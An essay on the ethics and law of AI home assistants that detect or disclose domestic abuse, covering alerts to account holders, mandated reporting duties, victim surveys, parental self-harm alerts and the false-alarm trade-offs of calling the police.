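Phone records expose victims in much the same way. Some victims save a hotline's number under "Pizza" or "Chinese food", according to an advocate cited in The Regulatory Review's *FCC's New Rule Protects Domestic Violence Survivors' Cell Phone Access* (2024). In 2023, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, adopted a rule requiring them to leave calls and texts to listed hotlines out of the logs that customers see, but keep an internal record of them (Federal Register, 2023).

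The larger companies originally had until December 2024 to comply, or longer if the FCC was late in preparing the list of hotlines. The list was late; according to TLP's *WCB Releases Download Data File Specifications for the Domestic Violence Hotline Database* (2024), the FCC did not publish its format until 20 December. The rule also applies only to phone companies' logs, so if a woman asks a speaker to look up the hotline, her request could still appear in the speaker's history.

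A call back can give a victim away within seconds, as the operators' call did in Tijeras.

### How dangerous is discovery?

The closest research concerns women who leave. In *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships*, Campbell, Webster and colleagues (2003) studied 220 women in 11 American cities whose current or former partners had abused and then killed them. For each killing, the researchers interviewed someone who knew about the relationship. They compared these women with 343 others from the same cities who had survived a partner's assault or threat with a weapon.

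The researchers calculated odds ratios, which show how much higher the odds of being killed were for women with a particular risk factor than for women who had not separated and whose partners were not highly controlling.

| The woman's situation | Odds of being killed, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Highly controlling partner, not separated | 2.9 times |
| Separated after living together, partner not highly controlling | 3.1 times |
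| Separated after living together, highly controlling partner | 9.0 times |

The last figure fell to 4.1 once the researchers also accounted for threats and stalking. The woman's leaving had triggered 72 of the 220 killings and the worst incident for 32 of the 343 survivors.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because the women in most danger were probably less willing to be interviewed as survivors. The researchers also had to rely on friends and relatives for information about the women who had died. An odds ratio doesn't show how many women are killed after leaving an abuser, and such killings are rare.

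Campbell and colleagues concluded from their results that health workers should warn a woman not to tell an abuser in person that she is leaving. They advise her to go while he is out, then leave a note or phone him later. *Losing Control* (Johnson and Hotton, 2003), a study of partner homicides in Canada, also advises women not to tell their partners about plans to leave. An assistant that passed on such a plan would undo these precautions. However, the study by Campbell and colleagues doesn't show that an alert on a phone leads to violence, because they didn't examine how the killers had learned that their partners were leaving, and a device can reveal many things that have nothing to do with a separation.

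Abusers don't always become more violent when they learn that a victim has sought help. In Campbell and colleagues' study, the odds of being killed were about two-thirds lower if the police had previously arrested the abuser for domestic violence. Felson and colleagues also found no sign that abusers retaliated against victims who called the police. But in all those cases the police knew about the abuse, whereas an alert to the account holder informs the abuser without bringing anybody to the house.

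Doctors in England face a similar problem with medical records. Since November 2022, general practices have had to let patients with online accounts see every new entry, and an abuser can force a patient to show him the record. The Royal College of General Practitioners warns that what he finds may lead to worse violence. NHS Somerset (2023) tells staff that patients are in most danger when they start to disclose abuse or try to leave. In the BMA's *GPs urged to adopt opt-in approach to online patient record access*, Ellen Miller of the charity Refuge said that some survivors might not know their records were already online. Many smart speaker users probably don't know about the device's transcripts either.

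These professional warnings don't measure how often discovery leads to an attack, but they are consistent with the accounts of retaliation that victims and advocates gave Stephenson and colleagues. That is enough reason to design an assistant on the assumption that discovery can be dangerous.

### The same words in two homes

Suppose Nora, alone in her kitchen, asks the speaker, "My husband hurt me again last night. Where can I go on Friday while he's at work?" The assistant suggests a women's refuge and marks the request as a possible sign of abuse. The speaker could be running on Nora's account or on that of her husband, Paul.

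| What the assistant does next | Nora holds the account | Paul holds the account |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the account holder a message | Nora gets the refuge's number in writing | Paul learns that she plans to leave on Friday |
| Sends nothing | Nora still has the spoken answer | Paul can still find her question in the voice history |
| Answers truthfully when the account holder asks about it | Nora can get the number again | Paul can find out what she asked |

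A message to the account holder would do little for Nora, who already knows what she said, but it could reveal to Paul what she most needs to hide. Even if the assistant recognises Nora's voice and sees that the account is hers, the message could still reach Paul, because he may have got into her account, as abusers often do.

A simple calculation shows how sure the assistant would need to be. Let *p* be the probability that only the victim sees the message, *b* the benefit if so, and *h* the harm if the abuser sees it. Sending the message does more good than harm on average only if

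*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

If the harm is ten times the benefit, *p* must be more than 10/11, or about 91 percent. Nobody has measured the real values. But when the benefit is as small as Nora's, even a modest chance that Paul will see the message is a good reason not to send it.

If Paul holds the account, he could find out about Nora's question even if the assistant doesn't message him. To protect her, the company would also have to keep the question out of the voice history, the evening summary and the search results.

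If the assistant hears Paul attack Nora and alerts him, he learns only that the device detected the attack and may have recorded it. He could then delete any recording before Nora has a chance to use it as evidence.

### Withholding is different from lying

An assistant withholds information when it leaves something out, and lies when it states something that its own records show to be false. NHS England recommends a form of withholding for medical records. Doctors should hide from the online view any entries that could endanger a patient, but they must not delete them, so other staff can still read them.

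NHS Digital's *Safeguarding your patients* warns that hiding a consultation in a patient's online record can also be dangerous, because an abuser who sees that it is hidden may conclude that the patient talked about the abuse, and may harm the patient as "punishment". Some patients have a proxy, a person with permission to use their online record, and telling an abusive proxy that his access is ending can put the patient at risk.

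The American rule that keeps hotline calls out of call logs applies to every customer, so an abuser learns nothing from their absence. Makers of assistants could likewise keep requests for helplines and refuges out of the visible history in every home. If they hid such requests only where they suspected abuse, an abuser who knew that the requests normally appear could work out why one was missing.

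A direct question is harder to deal with. Suppose Paul asks, "What did my wife ask you today?" If the assistant answered that question yesterday but refuses today, he will know that something has changed. It would be safer if the assistant always said that it doesn't share what other adults ask it, whether Nora had asked about a refuge or a recipe. That answer would be true and would reveal nothing about that day.

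The assistant would be lying if it told the account holder "She didn't ask me anything" when she had. It would also be lying if its evening summary described a quiet night after the camera had recorded screams, even though nobody had asked a question. A summary that never covered arguments or distress would be honest, provided the company told customers that it left them out.

There is a serious case for lying. Most people would lie to a violent man who asked where his wife had gone, and would think it right. Refusing to answer may anger an abuser, who could then replace the speaker with one that gives him more information or force Nora to show him her own account. On a given evening, a lie might be the safest answer for her.

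But for a product in millions of homes, consistently refusing to answer is a better policy than lying. Paul may be able to check a false answer against a camera clip or a phone bill, and if he caught the assistant lying, he would have good reason to think it was protecting somebody. Other customers would also have to wonder whether their own assistants were telling the truth, including a mother who asks whether her baby has been crying. A company can publish a rule that its assistant always refuses certain questions, and the rule will still work. If it announced that the assistant sometimes lies to suspected abusers, those people would stop believing its answers.

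### What an honest account holder is entitled to know

Most account holders are not abusers, and some have good reason to want these alerts. Parents may install a camera because they leave a baby with a nanny. A woman may put one in the home of her father, who has dementia and depends on a paid carer. If the camera picks up screaming and the assistant doesn't alert the account holder, a helpless person could be left alone with somebody violent. These customers can fairly object that a rule against telling the account holder, though meant to protect victims, would protect the abuser in cases like theirs.

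Account holders have the strongest claim to be told when they are responsible for someone who can't seek help and are not suspected of the abuse themselves. Their claim is much weaker when the person at risk is a competent adult, because she should decide who learns that she has asked for help. An assistant could therefore alert parents when a young child seems to be in danger from a carer, but not tell one adult about another's requests for help.

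Even this would have a drawback. If an intruder attacked a woman while her husband was away, he might not get an alert about her screams unless she had agreed to share such alerts with him. Giving her that choice would require private settings for each resident.

The rule would also be hard to apply, because the assistant depends partly on the account holder to tell it who lives in the home. A controlling man could list his wife as the nanny. He could also ask about the children to find out what she had been doing.

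Under American health privacy law, a doctor must normally share a child's medical information with a parent, or a dependent adult's with a guardian. But according to *Personal Representatives*, guidance from the US health department, the doctor may refuse if they reasonably believe that the parent or guardian is abusing the patient or that sharing the information would endanger the patient. This exception relies on professional judgement about a particular patient. A doctor can ask the patient questions in private, whereas an assistant may have heard only one sentence.

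### Alerts to parents about self-harm

Technology companies have begun to alert parents when teenagers talk to chatbots about self-harm. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced these alerts in July for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Software flags a conversation with Meta AI, the company's chatbot, and a person reviews it before Meta sends the alert. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be mistaken.

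OpenAI has a similar system for ChatGPT. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts, and trained reviewers then check conversations that the software flags. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent receives a warning and some advice but can't read the conversation.

Google seems to be preparing its own version. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, November 2026) describes text found in the code of Google's Android app that reads, "Your parent will be notified if Gemini detects chats related to hurting yourself". The code doesn't show what the parent would see, and Google may never release the feature.

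Such an alert can save a child's life if the parent is safe and didn't know the child was at risk. The parent can lock away medicines, stay with the child and call a doctor. In that case Meta's policy on unclear conversations makes sense, because an awkward talk after a mistaken alert is far less bad than a death that an alert could have prevented.

The same alert puts a child at risk when a parent is causing the distress. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she wants to die because her father beats her. Even if the alert he receives mentions only self-harm, he may demand to know what she said. Meta's reviewers might notice the abuse when they read the conversation, but the company's announcement describes no exception for abusive parents. Alerting parents in unclear cases would then be most harmful to children who are in danger at home.

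OpenAI lets teenagers link to only one parent at a time, so a girl with a violent father could link to her mother instead. If she had already linked to her father, she could end the connection, but OpenAI would notify him. Adults have more choice, because a separate feature lets them name any trusted person, whom OpenAI may contact if it detects a serious risk of suicide.

Sending these alerts safely would be harder for a home assistant. It would have to recognise that a child was speaking, and on a shared speaker the parent might overhear the conversation anyway. The account holder may also be the only parent the system has on record.

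Google's draft text would at least warn the child in advance. Schenck and AssembleDebug worry that the warning could stop teenagers from talking about self-harm at all, which would leave their parents knowing even less. That is a drawback in a safe home, but the warning helps a child who is afraid of a parent, because the child can decide to tell a teacher or a doctor instead.

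## Are mandated reporters a good model for an assistant?

A mandated reporter is someone the law requires to report suspected abuse, usually because of their profession. In most American states, a teacher who suspects that a parent is beating a pupil must tell the authorities, even if the child begs her not to. An assistant could in theory have the same duty, and it may hear more of a family's life than any teacher does.

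### Who has to report what

Americans generally don't have to report a crime they know about or help somebody in danger, as Zenor explains in *If You See Something, Say Something* (2021), a law review article about AI in the home. Mandated reporting laws are exceptions that place a duty on people who are responsible for others, such as doctors and social workers.

Reporting duties are broadest when the suspected victim is a child. The Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), an official survey of state laws as of May 2023, found that 46 states list professions whose members must report suspected abuse or neglect. All 46 include health workers, 44 include school staff and 36 include child care providers. In 17 states everybody must report, and four of those states don't list any professions.

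A mandated reporter usually needs only a reason to suspect abuse, not proof. In every state, people with no duty to report may still do so, and the law protects them if they do. This is called permissive reporting.

States also have reporting laws that cover older people, and adults with disabilities who may be unable to protect themselves. These reports typically go to Adult Protective Services. The Department of Justice's *Victims' Rights and Reporting Obligations* notes that the requirements vary by state.

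Far fewer people have to report violence against other adults. Most American laws on this apply to health workers and depend on the kind of injury. *Experiences of Domestic Violence in Adult Patients with Brain Injury*, a medical review, counts at least 40 states that require reports of injuries from deadly weapons and at least 18 that require them for injuries from illegal acts. An older count, *Violence-inflicted injuries*, found only seven states with a specific duty to report injuries from domestic violence. In many states a doctor may therefore have to report a stab wound but not a bruise, and wouldn't have to report coercive control without an injury.

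California has one of the broadest reporting rules. Health workers there must tell the police, whether or not the patient agrees, if they reasonably suspect that somebody has injured a patient through assault or abuse. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 3127* (2024), a health worker who fails to report faces up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

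Norway's penal code requires everyone to try to prevent certain serious crimes, including abuse in close relationships, by telling the police or in some other way. This duty overrides professional confidentiality. *Compliance with mandatory reporting of intimate partner violence among professionals in Norway* describes such duties as a way to stop violence before it becomes fatal. But the Norwegian duty applies only when the crime seems certain or more likely than not, a much higher standard than the American "reason to suspect".

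Therapists have a separate duty when a patient threatens somebody else. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or telling the police.

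Many states now have "Tarasoff laws", which typically apply only when there is some combination of an explicit threat, an imminent risk of serious physical harm and a victim whom the therapist can identify. A raised voice would rarely meet those conditions, but a man's threat, made to an assistant, to kill his wife that night might meet all three.

### Photo laboratories and online companies

Long before smart speakers existed, workers who developed customers' film faced a similar problem, because they sometimes saw evidence of child abuse. According to the Children's Bureau, twelve states list film or photograph processors as mandated reporters, and six list computer technicians. Most of these states specify that the duty covers images of a child in a sexual act. A technician who comes across such an image while repairing a laptop must report it but doesn't have to search for more.

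Federal law treats online companies in much the same way. Once Google concluded that the photographs taken by Mark, the San Francisco father, showed apparent abuse, it had to report them. But Google chose to scan them, and the statute states that companies don't have to monitor their customers or search for such material.

Companies' freedom not to search also affects whether evidence can be used in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own, so courts have generally accepted evidence from scans that a company chose to run. If a law forced companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were working for the police and needed a warrant.

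A similar law would therefore require the maker of a home assistant to report abuse that it knew about, but the maker could still sell a speaker that never listened for abuse. The law might even discourage companies from building a detector, because a company that didn't look for abuse would have nothing to report. It would also be harder to define what counts as knowing about abuse, because a scream is at most evidence of a crime, while possessing an image of child sexual abuse is itself a crime.

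### Zenor's argument

Jason Zenor, who teaches communication at the State University of New York at Oswego, has written the fullest legal discussion of whether a home assistant should report. He describes the assistant as something between an acquaintance and a confidant. People may talk to it as they would to a friend, but it can record what they say and keep the recording indefinitely.

Zenor concludes that an ordinary commercial assistant has no duty to report. Its maker has not taken on the kind of responsibility for a resident that a doctor has for a patient, and the law doesn't treat what residents tell the assistant as confidential. But he thinks the company could be liable in places that punish anyone who fails to report abuse.

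That exception is probably narrower than it sounds. The universal duties in the 17 American states concern children, so they wouldn't cover an attack on an adult partner. A court would also have to decide whether a company "suspects" abuse when its software has given a sound a high score but no employee has heard it.

A duty could arise later in several ways. If an assistant became a certified counsellor, it might have the same obligations as a human one, including a duty to report when a patient was likely to hurt somebody. A company could also promise in its terms of service that the assistant would report violence, and would then have to keep that promise. Or a victim could sue for negligence. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused an injury the company could have foreseen.

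Zenor expects public opinion to matter too. People often forgive a neighbour who missed the signs of abuse, but they may be less forgiving of a machine that was in the room. A company might then start reporting to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, even if no law required it.

*Tort Law vs. Privacy* (2014), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that the threat of negligence suits can push companies to collect and disclose information about people. This pressure could grow as surveillance becomes cheaper, because courts are more likely to treat it as part of the reasonable care that a company owes. Once a speaker can detect screams at almost no cost, a victim's family could argue that the manufacturer was careless to leave the function out. The company's safest response might be to make every speaker report its owner to the authorities, without legislators ever having voted on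 it.

Zenor's proposal is more cautious. He thinks companies that want their assistants to report should tell customers so and consider making the function optional. He thinks an opt-in system, which stays off until a customer turns it on, would be the most practical choice for a company that only wants to avoid liability.

He also considers permissive reporting laws, which would protect a company from lawsuits when its assistant reported. His argument is less clear here. His example is photo developers, whom the law requires to report, and from this he concludes that home AI "should have to report such cases". That would take a mandatory law, which punishes companies for not reporting, rather than a permissive one. He is cautious again by the end of the article, where he warns that even allowing reports without the user's consent would greatly change the privacy people expect at home.

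Zenor describes a warning to the victim as a "less drastic approach" than a report to the police. An assistant could tell her that the violence seemed to be getting worse, or that somebody was using the home's devices to watch her. It would have to be discreet, because abusers use control to harm their victims. He thinks a warning could help people who are in denial about the abuse, although many victims already know that they are in danger and need somewhere to go.

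The opt-in is the weakest part of the proposal because Zenor doesn't ask which resident would make the choice. He compares the assistant to a guest. Under American law, people who invite a guest into their home accept the risk that the guest will repeat what he sees. That reasoning may be fair to the person who bought the speaker, but other residents may never have agreed to it. In most homes the account holder would decide whether to turn reporting on. An abuser who controlled the account could leave it off, and a considerate account holder could agree to have the police called without asking the woman he lived with.

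### Do mandatory reports help victims?

Supporters of mandatory reporting want to protect victims and spare them from having to report a partner themselves. *Service Providers' Attitudes Toward Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* adds that a report creates an outsider's record of the abuse, which may later help a victim in court. A doctor can also truthfully tell an angry husband that the law required the report.

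The largest survey of victims' own experience had discouraging results. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 2,462 adults who had contacted the National Domestic Violence Hotline by online chat in spring 2015 and filled in the survey while they waited for an advocate.

| What the survey asked | Result |
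|---|---|
| Had not asked somebody for help, for fear that the person would have to report it | 35% |
| Had received a warning that the person they asked might have to report | 15% |
| Changed what they said after such a warning | 61% of those warned |
| Had asked for help from someone who then made a report | 8% |
| The report made things much worse | 51% of those reported |
| The report made things much better | 2% of those reported |

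Of the people whose disclosures led to a report, 83 percent said the report made things worse or made no difference. Some described a partner who became more violent after the police came, and others lost their children. Only white women described anything positive about the police or courts.

These results come from about 8 percent of the sample, or some 200 people, and like the hotline's other surveys, this one probably over-represents bad experiences. Lippy and colleagues asked whether anybody had ever reported what the respondent told them, but not whether the law required it, so some of these reports may have been voluntary. They also didn't compare these victims with similar victims whose abuse nobody had reported. The results therefore don't contradict the research in which repeat assaults were less common after the police knew. They describe a victim's whole situation, including her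 home and children, which can get worse even if the assaults stop.

The survey gives better evidence about people who didn't ask for help, because they can say why. Among those who said whom they had avoided asking, 29 percent named a relative or friend and 28 percent a health worker. About a fifth had told nobody. Children may be even more reluctant. Youth Today's opinion article *Domestic violence survivors say mandatory reporting laws made their lives worse* (2017) cites a figure that 48 percent of survivors under 18 had not asked somebody for help because of these laws.

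Mandated reporters often warn a victim before she says too much, which lets her decide what to disclose. In Lippy and colleagues' survey, about a third of those who changed what they said held back or misrepresented what had happened, and 23 percent stopped seeking help from the reporter or from anyone. Only 2.5 percent decided to tell everything so that there would be a report. An honest company would have to give every customer a similar warning about its assistant, and many victims would then probably not ask it for help.

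Not all victims oppose these laws. Jordan and Pritchard's *Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence* (2018) surveyed 388 women who had used domestic violence shelters in Kentucky. According to Lippy and colleagues' summary, few of the women opposed mandatory reporting outright, but nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known that it would report them. A woman can think that doctors in general should report abuse and still not want her own doctor to report it. Jordan and Pritchard also warn that weaknesses in earlier studies make it hard to say whether these laws protect women or endanger them.

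Research on child abuse raises doubts about giving everyone a duty to report. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt compared American states in *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (2017) and found that states where everyone must report did not confirm more physical abuse. States differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the wider duty achieves nothing. But it gives little reason to expect that millions more reporters, human or electronic, would find many more abused children.

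### Attempts to narrow the laws

Legislators in several states have reconsidered the duty to report injured adults. Kentucky once required anyone who suspected domestic abuse to report it, which was one of the widest duties in the country. In 2017 its legislature replaced that duty with one that depends largely on the victim's wishes. Professionals must now report domestic violence to the police if the victim asks them to, and must tell the victim where to find help.

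California's legislators have tried and failed three times to do something similar. The latest bill, AB 3127, would still have required health workers to report gunshot wounds, life-threatening injuries from violence, and the abuse of children or dependent adults. They would have reported other injuries only at the patient's request. They would also have had to offer to connect the patient with an advocate, in a live conversation if possible. The Assembly passed the bill 42 to 15 in May 2024, but it died in a Senate committee that August, according to CalMatters' *AB 3127* (2024).

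Supporters of the bill relied heavily on the hotline survey and argued that patients avoid doctors who might report them. Several large medical organisations, including the American Medical Association, also oppose mandatory reporting of partner violence. The bill's opponents included prosecutors, emergency nurses and the state's association of sexual assault examiners. The examiners told the California Senate Committee on Public Safety that 47 percent of people killed in domestic violence had seen a health worker in the year before their death for injuries caused by the person who killed them. They argued that when the risk of death is high, an advocate can't keep a patient safe without the police.

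The 47 percent figure shows that health workers often have a chance to help, but it doesn't show that a report would have prevented the deaths. The opponents' point about support is stronger. A phone number is a poor substitute for a person who stays with a frightened patient and explains her choices. Kentucky's old system showed that a report can bring help as well as police, because the victims whom social workers managed to reach received at least a safety plan and information about local services. In most places, the police would be the ones to respond to an automatic report from an assistant.

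Both sides in California accepted a duty to report the most serious injuries. But an assistant would often have to guess how serious an injury is from the sound of the attack, whereas doctors can examine the wound before they decide.

### How an assistant differs from a teacher or doctor

Training is the easiest difference to overcome. The Children's Bureau counts 23 states that require training for mandated reporters. Typical courses cover the signs of abuse, how to respond to a child who discloses it and how to make a report, and Illinois requires a section on unconscious bias. A language model could learn all of this. But a nurse learns what to look for in a patient she can examine and question alone, and an assistant usually can't do either.

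The low legal standard for reporting also makes sense only with that kind of contact. A doctor who suspects abuse has usually seen an injury that doesn't fit the patient's explanation. In the earlier example of a million household evenings, only 8 percent of the detector's alarms were correct. If the law treated each alarm as a reason to suspect abuse, the police would receive thousands of mistaken reports even if the software worked as designed.

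Mandated reporters officially have little discretion, but they use a good deal in practice. The California bill's author cited research suggesting that 59 percent of emergency department staff in the state might not report if the patient objected. In Portugal, family doctors often consider reporting when the violence seems serious or life-threatening, according to *Barriers and facilitators of the reporting by family doctors*, and the country's health authorities recommend this approach. An assistant could apply one rule in every home. This would remove some human prejudice, but it would also remove the discretion that lets a doctor break the rule when she believes a report would get her patient killed.

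Consent matters more in the laws on adults than in those on children. A young child often can't ask for help or judge the risks, so other people have to decide. An adult victim may know better than any outsider what her partner will do when the police leave. Laws that require doctors to report adults' injuries already override her judgement, but she can usually decide whether to see a doctor and what to tell him. An assistant that made reports automatically could report an attack it had overheard even if she had told no one.

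A victim of abuse can't easily avoid a device in her own kitchen. A teacher sees a child during school hours and a doctor may see a patient for ten minutes, both away from home. A live-in nanny is a closer comparison, but she may not stay for years and won't remember every word. If a duty to report makes victims avoid doctors, the same duty for assistants would probably make some victims avoid speaking freely at home.

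The assistant's constant presence is also the best argument for giving it a duty to act. Some victims never see a doctor, and an abuser may keep them from seeing anyone else, so the assistant could be the only witness. That could justify having it offer help, but it doesn't follow that it should automatically report abuse to the police.

Mandated reporters are also personally accountable. They can face criminal charges or lose a professional licence if they fail to report, and 19 states require them to give their names. In 17 states, the law makes clear that an employer's policy doesn't release a worker from the duty. An assistant, however, has no duty of its own that could override its maker's instructions. The company decides when the assistant reports, so the company would have to answer for both false alarms and missed cases.

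The penalties could then push the company towards making too many reports. The law usually protects people who report in good faith and punishes those who stay silent, so a cautious person reports when in doubt. Teachers do this less often than they otherwise might because reporting takes work and they may have to face the family afterwards. A company could use software to send a thousand reports with almost no effort. A fair law would have to penalise careless false reports as well as missed cases, and nobody has much experience of writing such a law for machines.

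### What AI companies report voluntarily

Some technology companies already contact the police when no law requires it. Facebook built software to detect users at risk of suicide after several people broadcast attempts on its live video service. The software sent worrying posts to employees, who could give the police the user's location. Zenor reports that the company requested 3,500 "wellness checks" in 2018 and admitted after the first year that the software had flagged too many people who were not at risk.

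AI companies now do something similar with threats against others. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (October 2026) describes the arrest of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the conversation and an employee read it. The company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. The woman now faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

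The case shows why users may feel betrayed by such a report, but a company can also do harm by staying silent. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, it emerged that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Wilkins writes that OpenAI's staff had known about the conversations for months.

In the Florida case, software selected the conversation and people at the company decided what to do about it. Claude did not contact the police. An employee can read what came before the threat, consider whether the user was joking or writing fiction, and ask a colleague. If the decision is wrong, the company can find out who made it and why. Human review doesn't guarantee a good decision, and it means strangers read conversations the user thought were private, but it gives the company a chance to stop a mistake before the police act on it.

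The evidence was also much easier to judge than a recording of shouting and a crash, because the employee had the user's own written words, and they named a target. In that respect the case resembles Tarasoff more than a teacher's suspicion about a bruise. If a man told his home assistant that he planned to kill his wife, a company could review his words in much the same way and would have good reason to do so quickly.

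## Should an assistant ever report without being asked?

American law does not generally require makers of home assistants to report an assault on an adult, so for now whether to report is mainly a moral question. An automatic report could save someone who can't ask for help, but it would also take the decision to involve the authorities away from everyone in the home, including the victim.

### The case for reporting

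A device that waits for a spoken command may be useless to the people in most danger. A woman can't speak while her partner is strangling her or if she is unconscious. Other victims keep quiet because of a threat, like the one Eduardo Barros allegedly made in Tijeras.

Some of these assaults are fatal. In 2018 the United Nations estimated that partners and relatives kill about 137 women a day worldwide. Police who arrive during an attack may be able to stop it, whereas giving a woman a helpline number doesn't help if she is killed that night.

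Another argument for reporting compares the company to a bystander. Most people would condemn a lodger who heard a man beating his girlfriend in the next room and had a phone in his hand but didn't call for help, even where the law allows him to do nothing. A company whose software has identified an assault and could place a call seems to be in the same position. Its inaction looks worse still if the speaker sends an alert for breaking glass, because the company then acts to protect property while ignoring an assault.

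The comparison is stronger the more the company knows. The lodger recognises the voices, understands the words and can knock on the door if he is unsure. A speaker that only checks for its wake word doesn't identify other sounds, so its maker is hardly a bystander. Google's cameras fall between the two. Their software can label a sound as screaming or crying, but the label doesn't show whether the cause is an assault or a toddler's tantrum.

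### The case against building the device

Three scholars in Australia published a detailed ethical study of the idea in 2023. They think there is a strong case against developing speakers that detect partner violence. Their first objections are political. Relying on such speakers means treating violence as a problem inside one home, when much of it comes from unequal power between men and women. Many women go back to a violent partner because they have no money of their own or still love him, and a speaker would not change either of these. Governments may also feel less pressure to pay for refuges if these speakers are on sale.

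They are wary of relying on the police, who usually arrive after the violence has started. Police visits also carry more risk for some families. In Australia, First Nations women and women with disabilities already lose their children to the authorities more often than other women, and an arrested man may die in custody.

The scholars also expect blame to shift toward the women being abused. Once a speaker can detect assaults, people may expect women at risk to install one. A woman who didn't could be asked why she hadn't protected herself, even if her partner controlled every device in the house. They also say that relying on software implies a woman's own account of her life is not enough, though they accept that this objection matters little during an assault.

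One objection to surveillance is that the speaker would have to analyse household sound all the time, and the company or the police could later find other uses for that ability. A patent Google obtained in 2018 describes a home system that infers emotions from crying, laughter and raised voices, and that could monitor foul language. If companies advertised speakers as protection for women, they might also sell more of them to households where the abuser controls the account.

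The scholars concede that few of these results are inevitable. A government could fund refuges and also allow the speakers, and a law could limit what companies do with the sound. Even so, they advise opponents to object before anyone builds a working detector, because they think the moral position changes once one exists. A woman who turns it on in her own home doesn't create a surveillance society, and it may save her life. By the same reasoning, they argue, a company whose speakers could detect an assault in progress would be obliged to have them call the police, because otherwise it would be standing by while a man beat a woman, perhaps to death.

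### Can both claims stand?

Someone can consistently oppose building a technology and think people should use it once it exists. A town may be right to refuse a road through a nature reserve, but if somebody builds the road anyway, ambulances should use it. One reason not to build an abuse detector is that the company would take on a duty to call the police, with all the harm that might follow.

The argument is weakest where it moves from one woman's decision to the maker's. Her decision has almost no effect on what society expects. But if Amazon turned on assault detection for every Alexa customer, constant analysis of household sound would become normal, and the police would receive reports from homes where nobody had chosen to use it. The objections to building the device therefore still apply when the company decides whether to switch it on, though saving lives might outweigh them.

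In practice, it is also hard to say when a company moves from building an assault detector to using one. It might add screaming to the sounds its cameras describe, improve the label a year later, and then combine it with a transcript. Opponents who waited for the company to announce an assault detector could object too late. The company could also avoid the duty by never testing how well its labels identify assaults.

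### Does the duty survive false alarms?

A maker whose alarms are usually wrong doesn't know what the lodger knows. In the earlier example of a million household evenings, the detector raised 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Let *B* be the average benefit of sending the police to a real assault, and *C* the average harm of a mistaken visit. Reporting every alarm does more good than harm only if

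900 × *B* > 9,990 × *C*

The benefit must therefore be more than 11 times the harm. If human reviewers rejected nine out of ten false alarms, the benefit would only have to be about 1.1 times the harm. Sharma and colleagues' system raised a false alarm roughly every three hours, and at that rate the benefit would have to be nearly 1,500 times the harm.

So a high rate of false alarms doesn't automatically cancel the duty to report. Preventing a murder far outweighs eleven awkward conversations at the door. But *B* is an average over all real assaults, most of which would not have ended in death. Violence tends to fall after police visits, yet some victims lose their homes or children because of one. The benefit would also shrink over time, because officers who had found nothing at eleven addresses might take longer to reach the twelfth. And most of the people affected by the mistakes would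 never have agreed to accept them.

The three scholars recognize this problem. They warn that makers could be obliged to maintain a technology that fails because nobody trusts its alarms, and they suspect that some manufacturers would therefore side with the critics. But a duty to run a system that does more harm than good is hard to accept. It is more convincing to claim only that a maker must act on assaults if it can identify them with few mistakes. None of the detectors described earlier is that accurate. A less accurate detector might still oblige its maker to find out more, for example by having a trained person check the alarm before anybody calls the police.

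### What the builders reply

Engineers design these systems for violence that nobody else notices. The University of Missouri researchers behind the 2018 sound detector wanted it to alert the police when the neighbours were unaware and the users were away or asleep. That reasoning suits a break-in better than partner violence, where the users are often the couple involved and so are present and awake. Muraleedharan and Garcia-Constantino argued that microphones detect domestic violence more reliably than motion, heat or radar sensors. Even if they are right, microphones may not be reliable enough to justify calling the police.

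*AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), which favours using AI to protect people at home, accepts that abuse detection can bring false positives and cultural bias. It recommends that developers work with lawyers and ethicists to make detection more accurate, and it calls for legal rules that take account of privacy and domestic violence law. These steps could reduce false alarms about families who just talk loudly, but they would not change who controls the speaker.

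Supporters can also reply that abusers already use these devices, so leaving out a protective function doesn't make anyone safer. That is a fair point about homes that already have a speaker, but a weaker answer to the surveillance objection, because today's speakers ignore most of what people say between commands. One possible safeguard is to make assault detection impossible to turn off, so that an abuser couldn't disable it, but then the victim couldn't either, even if she had good reason to fear the police.

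### Privacy objections after the Tijeras case

After the sheriff claimed that a speaker had called 911, journalists asked whether anyone would want a speaker that could. Android Authority's *Always listening devices and the question of privacy vs safety* (2017) raised concerns that false call-outs could waste police time, that people might trigger them on purpose, and that such devices would make surveillance seem normal. Its best point is that nobody considers a personal alarm invasive, because customers know they are buying a device that calls for help, but a speaker bought to set timers is different if a later update lets it call the police.

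Alphr's *Smart speaker calls the cops on armed domestic dispute* pointed out that the dispatchers had listened to the Tijeras call as they would to a misdial. If a speaker called by mistake and the dispatchers heard nothing unusual, the household might never find out about the call. The couple were house-sitting and may not have known the speaker was there, in which case a notice to the buyer would not have helped them.

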